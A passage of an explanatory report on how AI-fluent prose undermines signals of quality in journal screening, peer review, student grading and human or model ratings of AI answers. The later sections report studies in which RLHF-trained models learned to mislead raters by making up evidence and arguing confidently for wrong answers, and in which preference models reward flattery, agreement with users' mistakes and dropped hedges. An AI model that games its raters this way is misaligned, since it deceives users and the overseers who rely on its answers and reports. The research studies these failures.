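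The formula can't be used to tell which name is right, because it doesn't measure whether a long word is necessary. "Mitochondrial" and "utilization" both have five syllables, but a writer can usually replace only "utilization" with a short word. Word length also has a large effect on the score. Raising the average from 1.8 to 2.0 syllables per word lowers the score by 17 points, about as much as adding 17 words to every sentence.

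Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, examined 638,937 abstracts posted up to April 2026. After 2022, the abstracts became harder to read by several readability formulas, mainly because their words got longer, but their sentences became less deeply nested, with fewer layers of phrases inside other phrases.

*Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) used six language models to rate the readability of abstracts published at a leading AI conference between 1987 and 2024. The ratings rose sharply after 2022, while traditional readability formulas showed a decline. The formulas may miss real improvements, or language models may prefer text written by language models.

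The evidence also conflicts on papers that people wrote themselves. In the preprints, complex prose was associated with success. Among papers with low AI scores at *Organization Science*, those that passed the journal's screening were slightly easier to read than average. Kusumegi and colleagues cite the experiment by Feld and colleagues to support a link between complexity and merit, but the editors in that experiment raised the papers' ratings by simplifying the prose.

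Feld and colleagues also describe earlier studies in which well-written papers had more, similar or less impact, depending on the field and the measure. So a rule such as "complex prose means good research" probably never held in general, even before AI. Writing style may have been a useful cue within some fields, where reviewers knew what good papers usually looked like.

### Does AI make the difference, or do its users?

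Jana Thiel of EDHEC Business School in France shares the editors' concern about the flood of papers but disputes parts of their analysis. Thiel (2026) argues in *In defense of more and better AI* that Flesch Reading Ease reflects an Anglo-American taste for short sentences and common words, and doesn't measure the depth of an argument. Thiel also objects that the editors chose the 30% threshold themselves, and that authors can let AI write more than 30% of the text while the ideas remain their own.

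The objection about readability is sound, but the case against heavily AI-written papers doesn't depend on readability, because the editors also report which papers were rejected. They acknowledge that their cutoffs are a matter of judgment but say other cutoffs gave similar results.

Thiel's strongest evidence is the editors' comparison of papers by the same author. In the online appendix to *More Versus Better*, going from an abstract with a score of zero to one written fully by AI is associated with a rise of 25 percentage points in the rate of rejection without review. Among papers by the same first author, the rise shrinks to 5.5 points and could be due to chance.

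Thiel concludes that the effect comes entirely from who uses AI heavily. That may be largely right, but the same-author estimate has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so AI could still make a substantial difference. Authors may also save AI for their weaker papers, which would make AI's effect harder to isolate.

Whether AI use causes rejection or only correlates with it matters to an author deciding whether to use AI. If it doesn't cause rejection, rewriting an abstract by hand won't get a weak paper accepted. The difference matters less to someone trying to predict a paper's quality, since signs of AI writing can be informative either way. Heavily AI-written papers could be weaker on average simply because of who submits them.

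The journal's data offers some support for this. The editors identified business schools that published more in prestigious journals after a ranking based on such publications appeared in 2005. These schools also had a larger rise in AI-assisted submissions after ChatGPT's release, perhaps because they reward the number of papers their staff publish.

Thiel is also concerned about authors from countries where English is not the main language. Papers whose authors all worked in such countries were 32 percentage points more likely to be rejected without review, even after the editors accounted for AI use and readability. Thiel suspects that reviewers sometimes mistake an unfamiliar way of building an argument for bad writing, but the data can't separate that from differences in topic or quality.

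Using AI did not detectably narrow this gap at the first screening. But in experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, ChatGPT made it easier to recognize experts from non-English-speaking countries. Correcting someone's English may help less when a journal also expects a particular style of argument.

At *Organization Science*, then, heavily AI-written papers did not generally fool the editors. The Organization Science AI Task Force's *More Versus Better, Part III* describes such papers as "overwhelmingly desk-rejected" (rejected without review). That slightly overstates it, since 30% of those in the highest AI group went to reviewers. But few of them have been invited to revise, and almost all the papers the journal has published have low AI scores.

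Keeping these papers out takes a lot of work. The journal went from six to eleven deputy editors, who do the first screening, and from about 30 to 60 active senior editors. A journal without enough expert volunteers may have to rely more on quick impressions, and the experiment by Feld and colleagues shows that writing can influence those impressions.

### Typos in the reviews

Authors have a similar problem when they receive a review, because fluent comments don't prove that anyone has thought carefully about their paper. Typos suggested that a person had typed the review, but they never proved careful thought either.

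*The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) counted errors in ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2024. They used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, because ordinary spell-checkers mistook mathematical notation for errors. The rate fell from 7.79 to 5.54 errors per 1,000 words. The share of reviews with no errors rose from 31.4% in 2023 to 37.8% in 2024.

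Kim and colleagues call this "very soft evidence" that reviewers were using language models. The decline began before ChatGPT, and better spell-checkers could explain some of it. The share of error-free reviews also depends on their length, since a short review has fewer words that could contain a mistake.

Even in 2024, most reviews contained at least one error. A review without errors might come from a careful typist, from someone who used AI to tidy up their own comments, or entirely from a model. Authors would want to treat these cases differently, but can't tell them apart by spelling.

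The content of a review may be more revealing. By early 2026, more than 30% of the reviews at *Organization Science* showed some AI involvement. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper and accounted for each reviewer's usual habits. Reviews with more AI writing focused more on theory and less on data. These reviews had no detectable effect on whether the journal rejected a paper, possibly because editors gave them little weight.

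### AI reviewers and hedged papers

Some reviewers now use a language model to judge papers as well as to word their reviews. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance?*, tested whether such judgments depend on how confident a paper sounds. They took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 write a confident version and a hedged version of each, telling it to leave the claims and evidence unchanged. Six other models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10.

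The researchers counted a score above 4.5 as an acceptance. The table shows how often each model gave one version a higher score, and how often it accepted only one of the two.

| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Accepted only the confident version | Accepted only the hedged version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
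| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six models favored the confident version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 most consistently. Gemma3 and Qwen3 VL rarely changed their decisions, but only because they gave nearly every paper a score well above 4.5. Many of Gemini's changes were probably noise, since its scores varied widely across repeated reviews of the same text.

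The results show a penalty for hedging more clearly than a reward for confidence. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6. The hedged versions were therefore much further from normal academic writing. All six models scored the hedged versions lower than the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 scored the confident versions significantly higher.

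A further test on three of the models supports this reading. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores all three gave. Removing boosters (words such as "clearly" that strengthen a claim) had a smaller effect, and only Claude's scores fell significantly.

Some hedges express real uncertainty, so adding them could have changed the papers' claims. Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked that the rewritten papers kept their content, and the hedged versions scored slightly worse than the others on a measure of factual consistency. The difference shrank when the researchers removed the hedges and boosters before measuring.

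Every paper in this experiment had both a confident and a hedged version, so hedging was unrelated to quality. In real papers, an author who hedges honestly could get a lower score than one who overstates the same result.

The models showed no such preference between versions written in the style of native and non-native English speakers. The versions differed enough for a model to detect, since three of the models strongly favored the native style when the researchers told them to give weight to linguistic style. But both versions were grammatical and fit to publish, so the result doesn't show that the models would overlook bad English.

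An AI reviewer can be sensitive to hedging and still have some skill at judging papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the original papers agreed with human reviewers' scores slightly more closely than the humans' scores agreed with each other. Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, the model scored the accepted one higher about 71% of the time. A conference that checked only how well an AI reviewer agreed with human judgments could miss the effect of hedging.

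AI reviewers may also respond to AI-style prose. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) compared ChatGPT's ratings of research with experts' ratings across 34 fields. In many fields, linguistic complexity and length were more closely related to ChatGPT's ratings than to the experts'. At *Organization Science*, AI-written abstracts had longer words and fewer hedges. Human editors rejected most of these papers, but an AI reviewer might have rated them more highly.

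## What does a grade measure when any student can submit fluent prose?

A teacher who grades an essay judges the essay and also certifies that the student who submitted it knows or can do something. Teachers could treat these as one task as long as students usually wrote their own essays. Now a language model can write an essay that deserves its grade, even if the student who submits it has learned nothing.

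### What markers rewarded before language models

Marks have long depended partly on how an answer looks. In 1969 Jon Marshall and Jerry Powers had trainee teachers mark copies of the same answer that differed in neatness and in errors of spelling and grammar. Although told to mark only the content, the trainees gave lower marks to copies with errors. In 2011 Steve Graham and colleagues pooled experiments on handwriting and found that markers gave the same paper a lower mark when the handwriting was hard to read than when it was neat. Feld and colleagues found that presentation sways professional readers too, in a study where economists judged edited papers.

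Teachers had some reason to reward good writing. Many marking schemes give credit for style and structure, and students in an exam hall at least did their own spelling.

Marking is also imprecise, which leaves room for first impressions to affect grades. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites research from 1990 in which two people independently marked the same university exam answers. Their marks correlated at only 0.47 to 0.72.

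### Essays scored by machine

Automated scoring made the reliance on surface features explicit. In the 1960s Ellis Page built Project Essay Grade, a program that measured features such as essay length and word length. It weighted these measurements to match human marks as closely as possible, much as a phishing filter weights words. Later programs added measures of vocabulary, grammatical errors and organization.

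Such programs can agree well with human markers on ordinary essays, because students who write long essays with a wide vocabulary often have more to say. Les Perelman, who had run a writing program at MIT, showed that the programs can also give high marks to long essays that make little sense. In 2012 the New York Times reported that a scoring program called e-rater had given 6 out of 6 to a 716-word essay that Perelman had padded with nonsensical sentences, and 5 to a sound essay of 567 words. Perelman and a group of students later built a generator that turned a few keywords into pages of grammatical nonsense, and another commercial program gave one of the generated essays 5.4 out of 6.

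People may also write differently when they know a machine will judge them. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for pictures, with a bonus for the best. They told some that ChatGPT would choose the winners and others that a person would. Those who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, against 229) in less time. Both human and AI graders rated their captions 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations worse than others of the same length. These writers were also about twice as likely to paste in text from elsewhere. Students who expect a machine to mark their essays might make the same choices, though writing captions differs from doing coursework.

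### AI answers in a real examination

In the summer of 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues tested whether markers at the University of Reading would notice exam answers written by GPT-4 (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). They set up accounts for 33 invented psychology students and submitted 63 pieces of work, either sets of short answers or 1,500-word essays, to five take-home exams. They barely edited GPT-4's text, and the markers did not know about the test.

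Markers raised concerns about four of the 63 AI-written submissions, so 94% went undetected, and only two of the four reports mentioned AI. Markers flagged none of the 17 essays. The undetected submissions scored on average just over 5 percentage points higher than real students' work, which is about half the width of a British degree class. Only 16% of the real submissions beat the typical AI mark in the same exam.

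The real students worked at home and could have used ChatGPT, so this isn't a clean comparison of AI with unaided students. The AI did worse than most students in the one final-year exam, though that result is based on three essays. Both the models and the markers' awareness of them have changed a great deal since then.

The markers may have judged the text correctly and given good answers the marks they deserved. But those marks would normally have counted towards a degree, and no student had learned anything to earn them.

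### Better essays from students with AI

Most students who use AI do some of the work themselves, so the harder question is how much a better essay still reveals about them. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of them could use AI. A week later, everyone wrote a second essay on the same topic without help.

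A language model and people with postgraduate degrees graded the essays without being told which students had been allowed to use AI. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher the group with AI access scored.

| What graders rated | First essay, AI allowed | Second essay, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall quality | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Organization and structure | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Style and clarity | 0.29 | 0.27 |
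| Accuracy of content | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Use of evidence and examples | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about ±0.3, so the ranking of the dimensions could easily be due to chance. Still, organization gained the most while AI was available and the least a week later, which is suggestive.

Access to AI also seems to have helped students learn. Students with access scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test straight after writing and 0.21 higher a week later, although the later gain narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the first gain may reflect cheating, because students with access broke the rules of that test more often, whereas nobody broke them in the second session.

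These averages combine students who used AI in very different ways. The researchers read the chat logs and compared each type of user with the students who had no access:

| How students used AI | Share of AI users | First essay | Second essay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To explain and support | 61% | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both | 27% | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| To do the work for them | 9% | +1.50 | −0.14 |

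A teacher who saw only the first essays would have ranked the students in the last row highest. A week later, they wrote no better than students who had never had access to AI. The exact figures mean little, because there were only about six students in that row and students chose how to use AI. But chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop between the two essays.

### Do coursework marks still predict exam marks?

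If students increasingly hand in work that isn't their own, their coursework marks should become a worse guide to how they perform under supervision. The correlation between the two marks is a better test of this than the gap between their averages. If AI added 20 marks to everyone's coursework, the average would rise, but the best students would still get the highest marks.

Even honest marks don't correlate perfectly. The correlation to expect between two assessments is

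correlation between the underlying abilities × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

If two assessments each have a reliability of 0.6, which is plausible given how often markers disagree, their marks should correlate at only about 0.6 even if they test exactly the same knowledge.

*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) gives two benchmarks from before ChatGPT. In pooled studies where the same people took ability tests with and without supervision, the scores correlated at 0.58. Across 18 courses at an American university that moved its exams online during the pandemic, unsupervised and supervised marks correlated at 0.59.

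In spring 2026, Roberto Serrano set a take-home midterm for his economics course at Brown University and received about 40 perfect papers from 86 students. Many of these papers proved one result by the same convoluted route that ChatGPT produced. Serrano then held the final exam in person. Among the 59 students who completed the course, the average mark fell from 95.7 on the midterm to 48.8 on the final, and the correlation between marks on the two exams was 0.06.

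Topaz and Bahl checked whether less damaging explanations, such as anxiety or a harder final, could produce this result. In simulated classes where both exams still reflected each student's ability, the correlation was usually between 0.4 and 0.7. They also shuffled the final marks among the students thousands of times, and the real pairing showed no more pattern than the random ones. With 59 students, the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.3, but not 0.6.

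Even so, the marks don't identify who used AI, and they can't prove that students cheated. A final that tested very different skills from the midterm could also have broken the link.

A low correlation between homework and exam scores needs an earlier figure for comparison. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) reports correlations of about 0.50 in business calculus, 0.19 to 0.29 in a more advanced calculus course, and −0.18 in one class. The paper attributes the low figures to AI. That may be right, but advanced homework may always have been a poor guide to exam scores.

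In some courses, coursework marks are now too close together to rank students. *Designing AI-Resilient Assessments Using Interconnected Problems* (2025) describes a programming course in which 90% of the 41 students scored at least 90% on take-home quizzes that allowed AI, but only 5% did so in the supervised exams.

### Evidence from before and after ChatGPT

*Argus* (2026) compares exam marks from several years with a score that software gives each student's homework for signs of AI use. In spring 2020, before ChatGPT existed, students whose homework scored higher did slightly better in the exam (a correlation of 0.16). The correlation was close to zero in 2022 and 2023. By spring 2026 it was about −0.52 for both midterms and −0.31 for the final.

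Nobody was using a chatbot in 2020, so the software's figure for that year must reflect something students did themselves, perhaps setting out answers in a tidy or conventional way. If so, work that was once a sign of a slightly better student is now a sign of a weaker one. Kusumegi and colleagues found a similar reversal in scientific papers.

Mathematics is a useful comparison because some problems are much easier to paste into a chatbot than others. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied ALEKS, an online platform that many American colleges use to place students in mathematics courses. They compared word problems with problems that require manipulating an on-screen graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to a graph problem, rose by 85% in unsupervised tests and fell by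 25% in supervised ones. The fall has a wide margin of error, from 2% to 44%, but a change in the students or the curriculum would probably not move the two results in opposite directions.

The same split appears on a larger scale in Chinese schools. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 secondary students, most of whom had started using AI by June 2025. About six months after starting, students scored 18% higher on homework and 20% lower on closed-book exams. They spent about 45 minutes on each assignment, down from 64.

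A 20% drop is very large, and the estimate relies on students' own recollection of when they began using AI. Some students may also have turned to AI because they were losing interest in school. But users and non-users had nearly identical scores beforehand, and the drop was similar on county-wide exams where everyone answered the same questions.

Time may explain why this seems to contradict the Middlebury trial, where AI helped students learn. At Middlebury, students with and without AI spent equally long on the task. In China, most users finished their homework much faster, and those who still spent as long as non-users saw only a small drop in their exam scores. High homework marks could therefore come from students who had either learned the material or skipped it.

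### Have final grades lost their meaning?

Final grades usually combine coursework with exams, so they may be more reliable than coursework marks. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) analyzed more than 500,000 grades at a large public university in Texas. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses with more writing and coding, relative to other courses. The effect was larger where homework counted for more, and it did not appear in courses with more oral presentations. Better teaching or real learning would probably have raised grades in exam-based courses too.

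Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, found a much smaller effect at a public university in the Midwest. They compared courses by how much of the grade came from unsupervised work. They estimated that AI raised average grades in the most exposed courses by 0.01 to 0.07 points on a four-point scale, depending on how long they assumed the effects of the pandemic had lasted. Chirikov's equivalent estimate is 0.12 points. The margins of error mostly overlap, so the researchers disagree less about the size of the effect than about whether it matters.

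Average grades can stay level even when the wrong students get the A's, so Zumel Dumlao and colleagues also looked at how well admission test scores predicted grades. Before the pandemic, students who scored 100 points higher on the SAT earned grades 0.21 points higher, on average, than others in the same course. This link has since weakened across the university, but no more in courses that rely on take-home work than in others. The data rule out an extra weakening of more than about a sixth in the take-home courses.

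This is the best evidence that grades still sort students much as they did, and it should temper any claim that grades have become worthless. But the study's archive of syllabuses lacks computer science and business, where AI may matter a lot. The SAT also measures what students could do before college, so if well-prepared students are better at getting good work out of a chatbot, their grades would still follow their SAT scores even if they had learned nothing from the course.

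Instructors may also have protected grades by asking more of take-home work or marking it more strictly. Take-home work still made up half or more of the grade for the typical student after ChatGPT's release.

### Is writing with AI a skill worth grading?

Some teachers argue that graduates will use AI at work, so a grade should reflect how well students use it. On this view, the grade on an essay written with a chatbot can still measure the student's skill with AI.

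In the Reading test, unedited GPT-4 answers scored higher than most students' work, though producing them took no skill beyond pasting in the question. This suggests that before treating a mark as evidence of skill with AI, a teacher would at least need to know what mark the model gets by itself. If the model gets 70 and a student using it also gets 70, the mark doesn't show that the student added anything.

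It would also help to know whether students who do well with AI on one task also do well with it on others, and whether their marks predict the quality of their later work with it. An employer might reasonably want to know how well a graduate works with AI and what they can do alone, and one mark can't show both.

Producing good work and understanding it may be quite separate abilities. *Explain Your Code* (2026) compared the quality of programs that 216 students had submitted with how well they explained them in an oral examination. The correlation was −0.07, so the quality of a program gave no indication of whether the student understood it. The oral marks correlated at 0.42 with students' average grades across their degree, which suggests they reflected more than luck on the day.

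Practice with AI doesn't clearly improve what students can do without it. UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* describes an economics course taught in two sections. The 29 students in one section got guidance on using AI, and the 28 in the other were barred from using it. The students with AI were more engaged and confident, but did no better on the exams. With so few students, the study could have missed a modest difference. It also didn't test whether the first group had become better at working with AI, which would have required giving both sections the same chatbot and a new problem.

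## Are people who rate AI answers misled by tone and polish?

People who rate AI answers do a similar job to teachers marking essays, but their ratings also help train the language model. If a confident tone or extra length sways them, training can make the model sound better without making it more accurate.

### How ratings train a model

Raters usually see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a preference model to score answers. The model that will talk to users then writes many practice answers and is trained to produce more of the kinds that the preference model scores highly.

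The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the logistic function, which also turns a phishing filter's total into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores 1 point higher wins 73% of the time. Developers adjust the preference model until its scores fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. A choice doesn't record the rater's reasons, so the score can reflect anything that sways raters.

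Suppose, with invented numbers, that being correct adds 1.0 to an answer's score, a confident tone adds 0.8 and length adds 0.4. A correct answer that is short and hedged scores 1.0. A wrong answer that is long and confident scores 1.2. The difference is −0.2, so raters choose the correct answer only 45% of the time, even though correctness matters more to them than either tone or length.

### Why training favors tone and length

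If the model answers 60% of questions correctly and all its answers are short and hedged, its average score is 0.6. Getting every question right would raise the average to 1.0, but the model may not have the knowledge to do that. Making every answer long and confident would raise the average to 1.8 without correcting any mistakes, so training is likely to change tone and length first.

The damage is greater if the model started out hedging only when it was likely to be wrong, because those hedges would be useful to readers. With the same invented scores, raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one 69% of the time, so training tends to remove the hedges. Guesses and well-founded answers then sound alike, which is another case of pooling.

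Job applicants and fraudsters can remove only the cues they know about. But preference training reinforces whatever raises the score, so it can exploit weaknesses in raters' judgment that neither the raters nor the developers have noticed.

### What early studies found

By 2023, raters were missing errors in confident answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate answers overall and another group mark specific faults. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

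The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and carefully checked some of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the authoritative answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers counted fewer, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The instructions changed more than tone, however, since cautious models refused to answer 24% of the time, up from 3.5%, and the researchers had to leave those refusals out of the comparison.

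Length had an even clearer effect on training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models on three sets of preferences and compared answers of similar length from before and after training. If training had improved the answers in other ways, most of the gain in score should have remained in this comparison. They also trained models without a preference model, rewarding them only for approaching a target length.

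| Source of preferences | Gain in score left at similar length | Win rate after normal training | Win rate after training on length only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General questions (WebGPT) | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions (Stack) | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations (RLCD) | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates show how often language models, standing in for human judges, preferred each trained model's answers to those of its untrained version. These judges may favor long answers, but they did not judge by length alone. On the general questions, the longest of eight answers from the untrained model won only 48% of the time, even though these answers were longer on average than those from the model trained on length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a standard penalty, which stops a model from drifting far from its original writing, pushed the model trained on length to add description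 instead of repeating itself.

The preference model for the general questions had apparently learned little besides favoring longer answers. When the researchers balanced its training examples so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, its accuracy at predicting raters' choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Raters who got worse at spotting errors

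Errors that are harder to notice can do more harm than longer answers that waste a reader's time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured whether preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), made errors harder to spot. They hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to decide whether a model had answered a question about a long passage correctly. Ten students had ten minutes to judge computer programs and could run their own tests.

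In one version, the preference model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. After training, readers approved 9.4 percentage points more of the answers, although the answers were barely more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, readers accepted 70.2% of its answers, up from 46.7%. With a preference model made for this task, the figure rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For programs, the share of wrong answers accepted rose by 18.3 points.

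Besides using confident wording, the trained model selected misleading evidence or made it up, and built consistent arguments for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, so a rater who ignored tone could still have approved them.

The models were small by today's standards, and a reader with more than three minutes might have caught more errors. But developers also rely on raters with limited time, and a more capable model could presumably make a wrong answer more convincing.

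### What people reward in an answer

Raters may not realize how much length affects them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what people said they wanted from AI with how they rated its answers. They reanalyzed a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. Before starting, participants had said how much they valued qualities such as factual accuracy and helpfulness, but they were not asked about length or formatting.

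The table shows how ratings changed with an increase of one standard deviation in each feature, among answers to the same question and after accounting for which model wrote them.

| Feature of the answer | Change in rating, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the question | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Caution and caveats | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers about being an AI | −2.14 |

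Longer answers also seemed more factual to participants. But how factual an answer seemed had almost no link with its number of names and figures per 100 words, which the researchers used as a rough measure of how informative it was. In terms of the lens model, which Chen, Zheng and Zhu use, participants seem to have relied partly on length as a cue to accuracy.

That may have been reasonable, because the median answer was only 57 words long and a longer one may often have contained something useful. Nobody checked whether the answers were true. Length explains only a small part of the ratings. The best and worst answers to a question typically differed by 52 points, and adding all twelve text features that the researchers measured raised the share of variation they could explain only from 19.5% to 25.6%.

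People's stated values did not reliably predict how much weight they gave to the matching text features. Specific complaints were more informative, as participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight. To learn whether someone likes long answers, a developer would do better to look for such requests than to ask how much the person values "helpfulness".

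### Do models make better judges?

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often use models as judges. Some are preference models, and others are general chatbots told to pick the better answer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested both types on five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then rewrite them again without it. Because both versions had been rewritten, the side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four preference models and three chatbots.

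The preference models disagreed with people on 39.4% of the pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. Some disagreement is inevitable, since a majority of three people is a noisy standard. But the errors were also systematic. The models tended to prefer answers with more of the five features, while people slightly disliked them. Across the features, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices, which understates the problem because it ignores the difference in sign.

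This can be consistent with the finding that people reward length, because longer ordinary answers often have more content, while the rewritten answers contained padding. People may be fairly good at noticing padding when they see the same answer with and without it, but a preference model that has learned to associate length with quality may still reward it.

The preference models' training data offers some support for this explanation. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the human raters in that data had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and a mild tendency like that can become a strong one in a preference model. The models' preference for lists is less worrying because the people in the new test mostly shared it. Raters had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time in the training data, and the models chose it 89.5% of the time in the new test.

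People and the chatbots differed most clearly on flattery. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while the chatbots chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. The trained preference models chose it about as often as people did, but often in different pairs.

Agreeing with a user's mistake is a more harmful form of flattery. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five preference models on questions each model could judge correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored responses that agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases.

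### Familiar language and familiar style

An answer's language can sway a model judge even when the content is the same. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven model judges, including GPT-5.1, a right and a wrong answer to each of 11,478 multiple-choice questions. In one test, one answer was in English and the other was in one of 14 other languages. The judges were told to ignore the language.

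A fair judge should be equally accurate whether the correct answer or the wrong one is in English. When the question was in English, most of the judges were more accurate if the correct answer was in English, so they favored English answers whether or not those answers were right. When the question was in another language, the judges differed. One still nearly always favored English, and another nearly always favored the language of the question.

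One possible explanation is that judges favor text they can easily predict. Zhou and colleagues measured predictability with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. In one judge they examined closely, perplexity correlated only modestly with preference, at about −0.3 to −0.4. Adding the language of the answers improved predictions of preference, especially for languages such as Yoruba, which are rare in training data. The perplexity measure was noisy, so predictability could explain more than these figures suggest. Whatever the cause, a company that used such a judge to compare answers across languages could mistake good English for good content.

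Models also tend to favor their own writing. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separated this bias from real differences in quality by comparing each judge with a panel of other models. Llama 3.1 8B chose its own answers 18.7 percentage points more often than the panel did. After another model rewrote both sets of answers in the same style, the excess fell to 7.2 points, so much of the bias seems to have come from style. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the excess fell from 3.3 points to 1.4. The panel was an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human judges on only 74% of a sample of 100 comparisons.

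Replacing human raters with models removes some weaknesses, such as fatigue, but can add new biases or strengthen old ones. If the same kind of model also helps check the results of training, it may miss these biases.

### Does a hedge mean that the answer is doubtful?

As with human writers, a model's hedges are a useful warning only if it hedges more when it is wrong.

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 142 factual questions, asking each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of "this chief". For about a third of the incomplete questions, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer, and they guessed at the rest.

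Models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. Hedging was therefore a useful warning sign, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 44% of all answers. But three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, and 40% of unhedged answers were wrong, so the absence of a hedge was almost no reason to trust an answer more. Given one right and one wrong answer, a reader going by the wording would identify the wrong one only 56% of the time.

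The answers contained little warning even when the question was too incomplete to have one clear meaning. Hedging appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or stated an assumption about it.

Sadi and colleagues used the models' lowest reasoning settings and did not test the leading commercial models, which may hedge more selectively. They also did not count words such as "likely" and "generally" as full hedges, so some answers they classed as unhedged contained a weaker qualification.

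Preference models may be part of the reason for this lack of warning. Fein and colleagues set out how a preference model should rank answers to a question that it can judge:

correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong

They then added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five preference models favored wrong answers without the hedge over the same wrong answers with it. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. In the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, AI reviewers also gave lower scores to hedged versions of scientific papers. A model trained to score well with such judges would learn to drop its hedges, whether or not its answers were right.

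Human raters may be more tolerant of hedging. Cautious phrases made almost no difference to the ratings that Chen, Zheng and Zhu analyzed, although many of those phrases were safety warnings rather than admissions of doubt.

### How wording changes users' confidence

Users respond to hedges when they see them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers could also measure each model's confidence from its internal probabilities, which the participants never saw.

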